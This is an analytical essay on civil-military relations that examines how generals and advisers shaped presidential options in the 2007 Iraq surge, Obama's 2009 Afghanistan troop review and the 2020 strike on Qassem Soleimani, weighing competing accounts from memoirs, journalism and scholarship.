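Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, used the surge to test two schools of thought on civilian control, and argued that it supports neither: "professional supremacists", who follow Huntington, and "civilian supremacists", such as Cohen. There would have been no surge if Bush had followed his commanders' advice, but if he had simply overruled them, the generals might have revolted and destroyed political support for the surge at home. Feaver concluded that Bush's mixture of pressure and patience worked better than either approach would have.

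Feaver was defending a process he had taken part in. He ran the strategic planning office on the National Security Council staff from 2005 to 2007, as Lawfare's *Peter Feaver* notes, and he had helped write the October paper. Some of his evidence came from interviews with unnamed officials. Casey's memoir and Payne's interviews with the generals support his account of who opposed the surge, but they cannot show that a revolt would have followed if Bush had acted in June. Civilians also died during the delay. By December insurgents and death squads were killing 3,000 a month, according to Kagan and Kagan in *The Patton of Counterinsurgency*, though nobody knows how many an earlier surge would have saved.

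Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* (2011) recounts the journalist Thomas Ricks's objection that Feaver gave Bush and his staff too much credit and Petraeus and Odierno too little. In 2009 Ricks had cast Odierno as the dissident general behind the surge. emptywheel's *The Surge's Virgin Birth* dismissed that version as a myth Keane was promoting. Odierno did lobby for more troops through his contacts in Washington, and he told Payne that he had to be "very careful" because he was working for Casey at the time. But the White House staff had a five-brigade proposal in October, two months before Odierno took up his post in Iraq. A few officers and a few civilians who wanted the same thing probably found one another.

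A second post on the same blog, *Social Science and Bush Policy Towards Iraq* (2011), criticized Feaver for explaining a single decision but not why presidents handle troop deployments differently at different times. Payne's later article offers a partial explanation: Bush deferred before an election and imposed his view afterward.

Richard Betts and Michael Desch each replied to Feaver in *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (2011). Desch had argued in 2007 that the administration's disregard for military expertise had worsened its relations with officers, and he wanted to restore a division of labour much like Huntington's. The surge does not fit that division neatly, because the number of brigades in Baghdad depended on both the purpose of the war and how to fight it.

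The officers in the chain of command had a more personal complaint. Petraeus had talked with O'Sullivan for months while his only formal task was to revise the manual. Abizaid called Petraeus's and Keane's conduct "very unprofessional". Casey told Keane that he was advocating a policy "for which you are not accountable". When the chiefs heard that Keane was briefing the president, the head of the Army asked what he was doing in the White House "when we can't see the President". Petraeus said in his defense that the war was going badly and that by then it would have been useless to take his views to Casey.

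Casey had a point about accountability, since Keane would not have had to command the troops or answer for their deaths. But if a president hears only from accountable officers, all of his advisers may have a strategy to defend. Owens, in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, went further and blamed the uniformed military for opposing the surge and then trying to undermine it. His charge relies on a book by the journalist Bob Woodward.

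### Did the outsiders widen the choice?

The military already had the idea of reinforcement in the autumn of 2006. Casey had considered a large troop increase, and Pace's colonels listed "go big" as an option, but the chain of command had not given Bush a worked-out case for it. The National Security Council staff and the think tank supplied a troop figure, a purpose for the troops and a retired general, Keane, who was willing to argue for the increase in public. The political scientist Stephen Biddle told Payne that Keane had the military expertise the staff lacked, while the staff had the official position he lacked. Together they acted as a rival adviser and gave Bush a worked-out alternative to Casey's plan.

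Bush's options widened mainly in the direction he already favoured. His staff insisted on including a surge and ruled out withdrawal at the start, so the White House was also controlling the agenda. A president who leaned towards leaving Iraq could have asked other outsiders for a detailed withdrawal plan, and the Iraq Study Group had already published much of the argument for handing over to the Iraqis faster. Outsiders are less likely to help a president who doesn't know that an option is missing.

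### Did the surge reduce the violence?

Violence in Iraq fell sharply during 2007, but the surge was not the only change. Late in 2006, Sunni tribes in Anbar began to turn against al-Qaeda and cooperate with the Americans, a movement known as the Anbar Awakening. Under Petraeus, the coalition backed similar groups elsewhere, which became the Sons of Iraq. Some scholars also think Baghdad grew quieter because militias had finished driving people out of mixed neighbourhoods.

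In 2012 Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro argued that the surge and the Awakening reduced the violence together and that neither would have been enough alone. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of "Testing The Surge," Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012) objected that they had misread the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle for territory. In *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, a critic checked four Baghdad neighbourhoods and found that only two fitted the expected pattern, in which violence rose just before the Sons of Iraq formed there and fell soon after. The surge probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

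Gian Gentile, an Army officer who had criticised the new counterinsurgency doctrine, argued in an online debate about Feaver's article that Iraq would very likely have turned out the same with Casey's two extra brigades. Another commenter replied that Congress and the public would not have supported Casey's plan for long, so the realistic alternative to the surge was a rapid withdrawal. Gentile accepted that the surge helped convince some Sunni leaders that the Americans were staying for a while, which gave them more reason to turn on al-Qaeda.

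## The Afghanistan review of 2009

In 2006 Bush had to look outside the chain of command for a plan to send more troops. Barack Obama's commanders, by contrast, wanted to send far more troops to Afghanistan in 2009 than he did, and he spent the autumn asking them for a wider range of options. On 1 December he announced that he would send 30,000 and start withdrawing them after 18 months. Participants and scholars still disagree about how much of that decision was his own.

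The best-known account of the review is *Obama's Wars* (2010), in which the Washington Post journalist Bob Woodward reconstructs the closed meetings. The most detailed account of the military planning is by Matthew Brand, an Air Force colonel who was the historian at the American headquarters in Kabul and plainly admired the planners. Official records have been slow to appear. The Afghanistan War Commission (2026), which Congress created to study the whole war, reported in August 2026 that the White House had given it documents on the review only that year and that it was still waiting for others.

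### A new commander and a changing question

Soon after taking office, Obama approved 21,000 more troops for Afghanistan. A first policy review, led by the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel, endorsed counterinsurgency, which meant not only hunting terrorists but also protecting the population from the Taliban and building up the Afghan government. Riedel presented his recommendation as the sensible middle course between two extremes. Woodward wrote, in a passage quoted by The National Interest, "Everyone recognized this for the stunt it was."

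Robert Gates, whom Obama had kept on as secretary of defense, then replaced the commander in Afghanistan with General Stanley McChrystal, who took over in mid-June. Brand (2013), in *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign*, quotes Gates's instruction: "Go take 60 days, do an assessment, and tell me what you need." McChrystal took this as his chance to ask for troops if he needed them. He said later that neither he nor his deputy had expected to need any, and that the analysis changed their minds.

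Opinion in Washington shifted while McChrystal worked on his assessment. Casualties were rising during a recession, and fraud tainted the Afghan presidential election in August. Vice President Joe Biden argued for a smaller force focused on counterterrorism. In mid-July, Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Mike Mullen advised McChrystal to keep his troop request separate from the assessment, because readers would otherwise turn straight to the troop number.

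When the White House began to doubt that it wanted a counterinsurgency at all, the officers in Kabul were still working out how to make one succeed, as Gates had asked them to in the spring. This explains much of the later quarrel without assuming that anyone set out to trap the president.

McChrystal submitted his assessment on 30 August. Someone leaked it to Woodward, and on 21 September the Washington Post put its warning of "mission failure" on the front page. Investigators never established who was responsible. After a speech in London on 1 October, McChrystal was asked whether he could support a counterterrorism strategy like Biden's, and he replied, "The short answer is: No." Obama summoned him to Denmark, where they discussed the need to avoid seeming to campaign for more troops. By then the president could not turn down the request without rejecting a public warning from the general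 he had just appointed.

The leak of the assessment had made the military more careful with the troop request. McChrystal's staff printed only five copies and varied the wording slightly in each so that they could trace another leak. They handed the copies over on 25 September with instructions to open them at the same hour on 6 October. Approximate numbers still reached the press in early October.

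### How planners in Kabul reached 43,000

McChrystal wanted to be able to "show the math" behind any request for troops, so he had a small team work out the number in two ways. The team agreed to strict secrecy, and most of its members had graduated from the armed forces' advanced planning schools.

The first was a calculation of how many soldiers and police the war needed. The Army's counterinsurgency manual recommends 20 to 25 for every 1,000 civilians. The planners put the Afghan population at 24 million, the lowest of several estimates, partly so that nobody could accuse them of inflating the request. At 20 per 1,000, the war needed 480,000 soldiers and police, counting both Afghan and foreign forces, but it had only about 200,000.

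Nobody could find another 280,000 troops within a year, so the team asked how risky a smaller force would be. They ranked every district by its importance and the strength of its insurgency, and gave the high-ranking districts more troops per resident. They rated a total force of 328,000 as medium risk and one of 235,000 as high risk. Reaching even the high-risk level would take about 35,000 more troops.

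For the second method, the team asked regional commands what they could "scrape by with". The southern command wanted about three brigades, the eastern and western commands wanted one each, and the northern command was fairly content. After some refinement, the total was between four and five brigades. With support troops, a four-brigade force would number about 45,000.

Supply routes limited both answers. McChrystal had 12 to 18 months to show progress, and Afghanistan could absorb roughly one new brigade every three months, so four could arrive in the first year. The planners estimated 32,000 troops for those brigades and added 11,000 trainers, engineers, aircrew and other support troops, for a total of 43,000.

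The two methods were not very independent, although Brand presents them as confirming each other. Both assumed McChrystal's strategy of protecting the population, so neither could show whether a different strategy would need fewer troops. The calculation also assumed that commanders would carry out the strategy correctly.

The risk rating is harder to defend. Adding 43,000 troops would have brought the total to 243,000, just above the high-risk mark and far below the medium-risk one, but McChrystal's briefing described the option as moderate risk. The planners had reasons, chiefly that they had not counted the new Afghan units that would join the fight during the year. But the better rating came from their judgment rather than the calculation, and a president who saw only the word "moderate" would not know that.

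### What was on the list

In early August McChrystal showed Mullen six possible force levels. He had reduced them to three by 25 September, when he briefed Mullen and other senior commanders at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. General David Petraeus, then head of Central Command, had suggested adding a much larger one. The White House and Gates produced other versions during the autumn.

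| Option | Extra troops | Who proposed it | What it was meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and support | 10,000–11,000 | McChrystal | A stronger Afghan army and police; slightly better security in the south, with a high risk of failure |
| "Hybrid" | 20,000 | Biden, with General James Cartwright | Half the troops for counterterrorism and half to train Afghan forces |
| Gates's version | 30,000 | Gates | Training and protection of the population, with a smaller force |
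| Four brigades (recommended) | 40,000–43,000 | McChrystal | Much better security in the main population centres of the south and east, at moderate risk |
| Eight brigades | 80,000–85,000 | McChrystal, at Petraeus's suggestion | The same for the first year, then wider security by 2012 and low risk after three years |
| Obama's decision | 30,000 | Obama | A halt to the Taliban's momentum and a stronger Afghan force, with withdrawals starting in July 2011 |

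Accounts differ on how many troops each option included. *Was Obama's 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?* (Warden, 2013) lists the military's three options as 10,000, 40,000 and 85,000, but the Kabul planners counted 11,000 and 43,000 for the first two. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gives 80,000 for the largest. Eight brigades of the size the planners assumed, plus the same 11,000 support troops, would total about 75,000, so the published figures for the largest option probably include more support troops.

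The eight-brigade option looks a lot like a throwaway. Brand writes that almost nobody involved in the planning thought it politically possible for the president to send that many troops. He adds, reasonably, that planners should not drop a legitimate option because they expect a politician to dislike it. Petraeus also correctly noted a technical problem with the four-brigade option, which the staff had been calling "fully resourced" when by their own figures it was not.

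The eight-brigade option added little to Obama's choice in 2009. Because brigades could arrive only one at a time, the four-brigade and eight-brigade plans were identical for the first year, and he could have approved four and decided on the others later. McChrystal thought the smallest option would probably fail, which left the four-brigade plan he recommended. The list looked rigged, although the planners could give an honest reason for including each option.

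Obama went over the strategy with his generals, cabinet and vice president on 9 October. According to The Intercept (2021), McChrystal, Petraeus and much of the senior military were pushing for an increase of 40,000 to 85,000 troops. That was at least double what Biden wanted.

### The options that the military did not want to provide

General Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worked with Biden on the hybrid option of 20,000 troops. According to Woodward's book, excerpted in Outside the Beltway's *Woodward*, Mullen did not want to take the option to Obama and told Cartwright, "We're not providing that."

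If the account is accurate, it clearly shows an officer trying to keep an option off the president's list. It doesn't show that he succeeded, since the vice president was backing the option and Obama knew about it. As a member of the Joint Chiefs, Cartwright could have required Mullen to forward his dissent, but he could not have required him to have the idea developed into a proper plan.

The National Security Council staff also asked McChrystal's headquarters to examine a counterterrorism strategy. One of his planners thought McChrystal's years leading special operations forces gave weight to the general's view that counterterrorism would not work by itself and might make things worse. But the people who reviewed the alternative, and advised against it, had spent the summer building the case for counterinsurgency. Bendor and colleagues' model of biased design suggests that the review should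 also have included a comparable group of planners who wanted the smaller option to work.

Detailed planning also focused on the force McChrystal had recommended. At the end of October, military planners from several headquarters met in Qatar to work out how to move it, sometimes down to individual soldiers. The National Security Council staff had asked for a detailed list of the troops in the 43,000 option. By November, planning for that option was much further along than for any alternative, partly because the White House kept asking questions about it.

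Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul, gave Obama the most authoritative dissent. He was a retired general who had commanded American forces in Afghanistan, and McChrystal's team had briefed him on the troop request in September. He sent Washington two secret cables, on 6 and 9 November. *Obama Boxed In by Generals on Afghanistan* (McGovern, 2010) quotes him as writing that he "cannot support" the Pentagon's recommendation for an immediate decision on 40,000 more troops. Eikenberry doubted that President Hamid Karzai was an adequate partner for the strategy. Someone leaked the cables too, to the New York Times.

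The cables gave Obama an expert's reasons to doubt the plan but no worked-out alternative. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a rival restrains the agenda setter only by offering an option the decision-maker could choose.

### "You have given me one option"

Obama's national security team met for the eighth session of the review on 11 November. Woodward (2010) reports in *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* that the president challenged Gates, Mullen and Petraeus: "So what's my option? You have given me one option."

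Mullen protested that they had tried to present a range. Obama answered that there were four options on paper, but everyone had agreed that two were not close to feasible, and the other two were variations on 40,000 troops. The two infeasible options were most likely the largest, which called for 85,000 troops, and the smallest, the hybrid. That would leave McChrystal's recommendation and Gates's reduced version of it, which had the same purpose. Obama could choose how many troops would carry out a counterinsurgency, but he had no agreed plan for anything else. After a silence, Mullen conceded, "Well, yes, sir." He later explained, "I didn't see any other path."

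Obama also objected to the timetable. RealClearWorld's *How Obama Planned the Afghan 'Surge'*, which carries the opening of a newspaper reconstruction, describes him holding up a chart of troop levels. The chart showed reinforcements arriving over 18 months and leaving so gradually that American forces would be there for years. "I want this pushed to the left," he said, meaning that the troops should go in and come out sooner. He also worried about the expense, because a confidential estimate put the cost of a larger force at about $1 trillion over a decade.

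Petraeus told Obama that Afghanistan was much harder to supply than Iraq, where 30,000 extra troops had arrived in six months. Obama accepted that but made a faster deployment a condition of any increase, and the planners went back to work on the timetable. The first Marines landed in late December, and the last of the surge troops were in place by September 2010. The three brigades took about nine months to arrive, or roughly one every three months, as the Kabul team had assumed in July. Much of the time saved may therefore have come from sending fewer brigades.

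Late in the review, a separate request for 4,500 support troops added to the friction. The White House could easily see it as an attempt to push the total above the increase already under discussion. Such requests could also have an administrative cause. The paperwork for the troops sent in early 2009 had left out many of the support units they needed, so the headquarters in Kabul had to submit almost 50 supplementary requests. The planners had tried to avoid this problem in the autumn by including 11,000 support troops from the start.

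### Obama writes his own terms

The president's team eventually drafted three options of its own: about 40,000 troops, about 30,000, and between 20,000 and 25,000. Biden remained opposed to the end. Over the Thanksgiving holiday he sent Obama a classified letter explaining his view and kept it among his records of the debate, according to a report carried by Fortune (2024).

Obama chose 30,000 troops, the number in Gates's version. He also dictated a six-page document that one aide called a "terms sheet". Good Morning America reported that he wrote it after his advisers failed to offer a strategy that satisfied him. According to press accounts summarised in Truthdig's *Woodward Says Obama Advisers Doubted Afghan Strategy*, the document set out the objectives of the troop order so that the Pentagon could not reinterpret them.

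*Woodward describes Obama's incoherent "terms sheet"* (Small Wars Journal, 2010) said that the terms sheet resembled a legal contract and would embarrass Obama more than anyone. It is odd for a commander in chief to write to his subordinates as if he were closing a business deal, but there was a practical case for it. When Kennedy sent the Joint Chiefs questions about the nuclear war plan in 1961, they replied with reasons for leaving it alone. Written terms gave the Pentagon less room to respond that way.

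In his speech at West Point on 1 December, Obama said that the 30,000 troops would allow the United States to "seize the initiative", and that withdrawals would begin after 18 months. His advisers all supported the compromise. It was awkward for the planners in Kabul, who had to fit three brigades and their support into 30,000 places. Two brigades would have fitted easily, and three would have been manageable with 35,000. The planners freed about 2,000 places in the existing force, which brought the package to roughly 32,000, and NATO allies later sent several thousand more troops.

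### Whether the generals boxed him in

Woodward reports that Obama told aides at the time that military leaders were "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted." Brooks, Golby and Urben largely agree in *Crisis of Command*, writing that his generals signalled they would accept nothing less than an aggressive counterinsurgency. Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army officer, put more of the blame on the president. *Obama Can't Stand Up to His Generals* describes a leader who knew when he was getting "rolled" and still allowed it.

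Kori Schake, who had worked on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, disputes this whole account in *The Process Is Working*. She points out that Gates and Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's top policy official, helped develop the counterinsurgency strategy and defended it in public and in private. Both were civilians, so she concludes that the split was between the Pentagon and the White House, not between officers and civilians. She adds that the generals accepted less than they had asked for. Gates, in his memoir *Duty* (2014), also denied that the officers had coordinated a campaign to force the president's hand.

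Schake is right that the uniformed military did not do this alone. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the same fact for the opposite purpose, accusing the officers of colluding with Gates to narrow the debate. The fact that civilians joined in recommending a single strategy did not widen Obama's choice, and may have narrowed it. The president is likely to hear two positions when the secretary of defense and the chairman disagree, but here they agreed on the essentials.

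This also complicates the remedy that Brooks, Golby and Urben propose. In their reply to Schake, they call for Pentagon civilian staff to scrutinise military proposals routinely, with resources to match those of the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. Such scrutiny might have exposed the gap between the "moderate" rating and the calculation behind it. It would probably not have produced a developed counterterrorism plan, since the civilians in charge did not want one either.

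Mullen said in his defence that he could see no other workable course, and he may well have been sincere. Capable people had spent months on analysis that supported his view, but they had started by assuming the strategy, and nobody had given the alternative comparable attention. Warden argues that Obama should have chosen a smaller force for counterterrorism, because even a Taliban government would have posed at most a marginal threat to the United States. Whether or not Warden is right, by Feaver and Kohn's standard the president was entitled to see that option worked out in full, including its flaws.

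The White House could have insisted on this earlier. Obama had endorsed counterinsurgency in the spring, and his own defense secretary had invited McChrystal to say what he needed. The strategist Hew Strachan, whom Warden quotes, observed that McChrystal had to build his strategy from the bottom up because neither NATO nor Washington had clearly stated its political objectives. By November the president had spent two months asking officers for a choice between strategies, although he had not withdrawn his approval of the one they were carrying out.

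### Why a president might choose to defer

Some scholars think the argument about the military boxing in presidents should start by asking why presidents so often go along with the military when they have every right to overrule it.

In *Principals with Agency*, Hunt Friend and Weiner (2022) tested whether civilians defer to the military because they lack information. They compared decisions on special operations forces, where the military had a near monopoly on expertise, with decisions on cyber operations and nuclear policy, where presidents could draw on other credible experts. Civilians adopted the military's preferences in all three areas, even though those preferences contradicted what the president had originally wanted in the cyber and nuclear cases. Hunt Friend and Weiner conclude that civilians choose to defer, most likely because opposing military advice is politically difficult.

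They mention Afghanistan only in passing, noting that Obama and Donald Trump both eventually deferred to the military on keeping troops there. The 2009 review fits their argument in one respect. Obama had competing advice from Biden, Cartwright and Eikenberry, and retired officers on his own staff also had objections. But a president can hear from other experts and still lack another plan. Their comparison shows that more information does not reliably free a president from military preferences, though it leaves open whether a second planning staff would.

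In *Erosion by Deference*, Beliakova (2021) examines presidents who hand policy tasks to officers. She suggests that they do this to borrow the military's popularity, to avoid responsibility for a decision with bad consequences, and to keep the officers content. She warns that a president may be unable to take this power back, because the public gets used to treating officers as authorities on policy. Her cases come from the Trump, Clinton and George W. Bush administrations. Obama's conduct in 2009 matches them only loosely, because he held at least eight review sessions and dictated six pages of instructions rather than handing over the decision. But all three motives could have made him reluctant to reject McChrystal's request outright.

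Payne describes a wider set of tactics, drawn from the Iraq War under Bush and Obama. Presidents who disagree with their officers may defer to them, trade concessions, go around them to other advisers, or get them to recommend what the president already wants. All four are ways of avoiding the political penalty for a public disagreement. During the Iraq War, polls found that an average of 76% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 40% for the presidency.

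On this reading, the outcome in Afghanistan looks like a trade. The military got its strategy and most of the troops it wanted, and Obama got a smaller deployment, a date for starting to leave and the public support of his commanders. Payne's theory explains why such a deal would appeal to a president who had promised during his campaign to fight this war harder. The view that the military boxed Obama in and the view that he made his own choice can both be partly true, because the leak and the London speech made it harder to refuse the military, and Obama decided not to refuse.

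### What the lower number and the deadline show

Obama approved about 70% of the troops McChrystal recommended. This is weak evidence of who prevailed, because nobody knows what number Obama would have picked from a better list of options. He got his way if he ideally wanted 30,000, but he moved much further than the generals did if he wanted 10,000. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, emphasised that he had granted most of the request, leaving about 100,000 American troops in Afghanistan. The staff may also have asked for more than it needed because it expected the president to bargain, though the regional commands had instructions to keep their requests to a minimum.

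The deadline is better evidence of Obama's control, because it did not come from McChrystal's options and the commanders would have preferred more time. But the administration weakened it on the Sunday after the speech, when officials stressed in television interviews that American forces could stay for a long time, according to a New York Times report reposted by the National Security Forum (2009). Petraeus reportedly believed he could get "more time on the clock", but a senior adviser told him he was badly misreading the president.

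According to a news report among emails released by the U.S. Department of State (2015), some officers responded to the withdrawal date by speeding up their operations instead of narrowing them, and the National Security Council was discussing closer monitoring to prevent "overreaching" by the military and the State Department. So the terms sheet did not settle how the war would be fought, but withdrawals did begin in July 2011, as Obama had said they would. Replying alongside Schake to Brooks, Golby and Urben, Feaver counts the temporary surge and its timetable among the major decisions that civilians made for themselves, and cautions that civilian control does not guarantee wise decisions.

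Many participants think the time limit was unwise. In testimony summarised in the Afghanistan War Commission's *Obama-Era Afghanistan War Surge Debated By Key U.S. and Afghan Leaders* (2025), Lieutenant General Michael Nagata, who had served at the embassy in Pakistan, said it made Pakistani leaders doubt American seriousness. General Sher Karimi, a former head of the Afghan army, said his soldiers' morale fell when the withdrawals came and the enemy became bolder. Warden adds that the rush to build an Afghan force of 352,000 left many recruits poorly trained. Jawed Ludin, a former Afghan deputy foreign minister, told the commission that the timelines were "hugely unhelpful", but he also thought the war was already unwinnable by 2009.

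The deadline fitted the strategy badly, by the planners' own figures. They had described the extra American brigades as a bridge to hold the Taliban back while the Afghan army and police grew to about 400,000. They did not expect Afghan forces to reach that size until 2014, three years after Obama's troops were due to start leaving.

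## Strike options against Iran in 2020 and 2026

Hardly any of the planners in 2009 expected Obama to choose their largest option for Afghanistan, and he did not. Ten years later, Donald Trump's advisers reportedly gave him an option they thought he was just as unlikely to choose, and he chose it. On 3 January 2020, an American drone killed Major General Qassem Soleimani outside Baghdad's airport. Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that operates abroad.

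### The option that Trump was not supposed to take

On 27 December 2019 about 30 rockets hit an Iraqi base near Kirkuk, killing an American contractor and wounding four American service members. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia backed by Iran. Officials gave Trump a first list of responses the next day. According to a New York Times report republished by Firstpost, the list included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities or Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. The Pentagon also "tacked on" the killing of Soleimani, "mainly to make other options seem reasonable."

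Trump chose to strike the militias, and American aircraft hit five sites in Iraq and Syria on 29 December. Militia supporters then attacked the US embassy in Baghdad. Trump watched the attack on television, grew angry and worried that doing nothing would look weak. On 2 January, he chose to kill Soleimani. The Times reported that senior officers were "flabbergasted" and began to worry about retaliation against American troops.

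If that account is right, the staff assumed that Trump would rank the options as they did. That was a reasonable guess, since George W. Bush and Obama had both refused to kill Soleimani, but a throwaway option is safe only if the staff correctly predict what the president will choose. They also left killing Soleimani on the list as the situation changed. The strikes on the militia had led to an attack on the embassy, so by Thursday the milder options looked weaker than they had on Saturday.

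### What Esper and McKenzie say

NBC News gave a different reason why the option was on the list. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, urged him to have Soleimani killed. Trump said he would do it only if Iran killed an American, and he kept the final decision on any operation. After the rockets near Kirkuk killed an American, it would have been strange for the Pentagon to leave Soleimani off the list.

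NBC's sources also said that Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, presented the pros and cons of killing Soleimani and made clear that he favoured it. At a later meeting, military leaders told Trump how many casualties to expect from each option. They expected fewer from killing Soleimani at the airport late at night than from the other options.

Such a figure can be accurate for the strike itself but omit the people whom retaliation might kill. Five days after the strike, Iran fired 16 ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq. Nobody died, but the Pentagon eventually found that more than 100 American troops had brain injuries, according to The Dispatch's *Esper Paints Chaotic Picture of Trump Administration’s Middle East Policy* (2022). Trump may also have been unusually sensitive to casualty estimates. In June 2019 he approved a strike on Iran, then cancelled it after hearing that it might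 kill up to 150 people, according to the Iran Times (2022), citing Esper's memoir.

Esper denied that the list had been padded. "We didn't put any option on the table that we didn't believe in," he told reporters on 6 January, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon vigorously defends Trump’s decision to kill top Iranian general*. His memoir makes him sound less keen on the strike than NBC's sources did. According to The Dispatch's summary, he and General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pressed Trump to consider lesser targets at a meeting on 29 December at Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort in Florida. Esper endorsed the strike later, as intelligence came in that Soleimani was planning a large attack on Americans. By then, he writes, Trump had the "uniform support" of his national security team.

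General Kenneth McKenzie, who drafted the options as head of Central Command, has also published his account. It appeared in The Atlantic in 2024, and Middle East Transparent reposted it as *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran’s ruthless general*. When he took command in March 2019, he asked whether there was a plan to strike Soleimani, found the answer unsatisfying and told his special operations commander to develop one. On 28 December he recommended hitting targets only in Iraq and Syria, to avoid widening the conflict. His staff had seven targets in mind, of which four were logistics sites and three were people, including Soleimani. His first choice was to strike only the logistics sites. He also forwarded, but did not recommend, options to strike a Quds Force commander in Yemen, an Iranian ship in the Red Sea, and air defences and oil facilities in southern Iran.

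McKenzie's account nearly reverses the Times version, in which the option of killing Soleimani was included to make attacks on ships and missile sites look moderate. McKenzie says Soleimani was among the targets he was willing to recommend, and that he advised against striking the ship and the sites inside Iran.

| Account | Why Soleimani was on the list | When Trump decided |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed officials in the Times, via Firstpost | To make the other options look reasonable | 2 January, after the embassy attack |
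| Unnamed officials, NBC News | Trump had approved the idea in June if an American died | After the embassy attack |
| Esper's memoir, via The Dispatch | A contingency plan in case Iran escalated | After new intelligence on Soleimani's plans |
| McKenzie, via Middle East Transparent | One of seven targets in Iraq and Syria | 29 December |

McKenzie's date for the decision is hard to reconcile with the account that Trump ordered the strike because television pictures enraged him. McKenzie had aircraft waiting over Baghdad on 31 December, and held off only because Soleimani's plane flew on to Damascus. Trump may have given a conditional order at Mar-a-Lago, which McKenzie remembers as the decision and Esper as a contingency plan, and then confirmed it after the embassy attack. The newspaper's sources were also unreliable about the time. They said Trump authorised the strike at about 5 p.m.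 on Thursday, but McKenzie says Soleimani's car drove away from the aircraft at 4:42.

### What nobody can know about the motive

Several people drew up the list, and their motives may have differed. McKenzie's article is good evidence that Central Command took the Soleimani option seriously. His staff had worked on it for months, and on the Saturday evening he finished a separate paper on what might follow, because he knew that Trump "remained very interested in Soleimani." Officers rarely put that much work into an option meant only to pad a list. But the article cannot show why somebody in Washington presented the option to Trump, or what that person expected him to do.

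The Times gave no source for its sentence about the motive, and Milley's spokeswoman said that some of the characterisations in the story were false without saying which. Everyone involved also had a reason to slant their account. In the first days of January 2020, officials feared a war and might have wanted to distance themselves from the decision. Esper and McKenzie wrote after the danger had passed, when it was easier to take responsibility for it. McKenzie's accounts also differ in emphasis. He wrote in his article only that he "did not recommend against" the strike, but told Schifrin and Sagalyn of PBS in 2024 that it "was my recommendation."

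Surprise at Trump's choice is also weak evidence that the option was a throwaway, included only to be rejected. When Milley phoned with the order, McKenzie froze and asked him to repeat it, even though McKenzie had drafted the option himself. An officer can list a course of action in good faith and still be startled when the president picks it. A former official told Al-Monitor that some in the Pentagon objected to the strike because of the risk of escalation and its legal basis (*Pentagon pushed back internally on strike against Iranian military leader*). On balance, the claim that the option was purely a throwaway looks weaker than it did in January 2020, though someone on the Joint Staff or in Esper's office may well have counted on Trump to refuse. The slide that Milley showed Trump, along with its drafts, might settle the question.

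McKenzie's account contains a clearer case of a president choosing options his staff had not recommended. At Mar-a-Lago, Trump also approved strikes on the commander in Yemen and on the Iranian ship. American forces attacked a house in Yemen minutes after killing Soleimani, but missed the commander. McKenzie, who was not eager to sink the ship, had put off that attack, and it never happened. So a president can choose an unrecommended option even when the staff listed it only for completeness and not as a deliberate decoy.

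### Should anyone have kept it from him?

A week after the strike, three former Pentagon officials argued in the Washington Post that the option should never have reached the president. Their article, *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (Friend, Karlin and Schulman, 2020), sets out six tests for any option to use force. It should be lawful, proportionate, feasible and a real option, and it should serve the country's broadest aims and take account of politics. In their view, the strike failed several of these tests. It damaged the campaign against the Islamic State and the effort to stabilise Iraq, and it "skipped tens of rungs on the escalation ladder." They thought any standard review would have foreseen Iran's response and advised against the strike.

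Their case against padding the list with throwaway options is hard to rebut. A list with one option that is too mild, one that is too extreme and one that is just right works only if the reader knows the convention, or is "in on the gag", as they put it. They add that staff usually plan the throwaway options less thoroughly than the preferred one, so a president who picks a throwaway gets the least examined plan. Experiments would have to test whether an extreme option even pushes people towards the middle. If it does not, the staff run this risk without gaining any influence over the choice.

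The wider claim, that bad options should not reach any president's desk, leaves open who decides which options are bad. Lawyers can say whether a strike is legal and planners whether it is feasible, but judging whether it is proportionate or serves the national interest is largely the job the country elects a president to do. Trump had reserved this question for himself in June. If the Pentagon had dropped Soleimani from the list as too escalatory, it would have been exercising agenda control just as much as the chairman who did not want to provide options against al-Qaeda in the late 1990s. Feaver and Kohn's "right to be wrong" includes a president's right to hear about a dangerous option if he wants to.

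Friend and colleagues have a partial reply, because the filter they describe is hundreds of military and civilian experts, not one general. These include people at the Treasury who might have foreseen trouble in the markets and people at the State Department who might have moved Americans out of danger. Spreading the job across departments makes it harder for any one institution to rig the list of options, but it takes time and still lets officials remove a choice from the person with formal authority.

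In this case, leaving the option out might not have kept Trump from considering it, because Bolton and Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, had pressed it on him months before. If the December options hadn't included it, he could have asked for it, and he might have received a hastier plan.

Officers do filter options, sometimes for reasons nobody would object to. When Soleimani's plane flew past Baghdad on 31 December, someone at the Pentagon asked McKenzie whether he could shoot it down. Two fighters moved in behind it. Then McKenzie learned that it was a civilian flight with probably at least 50 innocent people on board, and he and Milley agreed not to fire. Rejecting a strike for that reason is very different from withholding an option because one disagrees with it.

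The argument is stronger as a rule about unexamined options. McKenzie had examined this one, and he expected Iran to respond, though probably not with an act of war. He moved people and equipment out of the main target before the missiles came, which Esper credits with saving 100 to 150 people and 20 to 30 aircraft. But Trump's advisers were telling him that Iran would not retaliate, a view that McKenzie says nobody at Central Command or in the intelligence agencies shared. Even Milley doubted that Iran would strike Americans directly. If McKenzie is right, the bigger failure was that the forecast of the people who knew most did not prevail when Trump decided, and keeping options off the list would not have fixed that.

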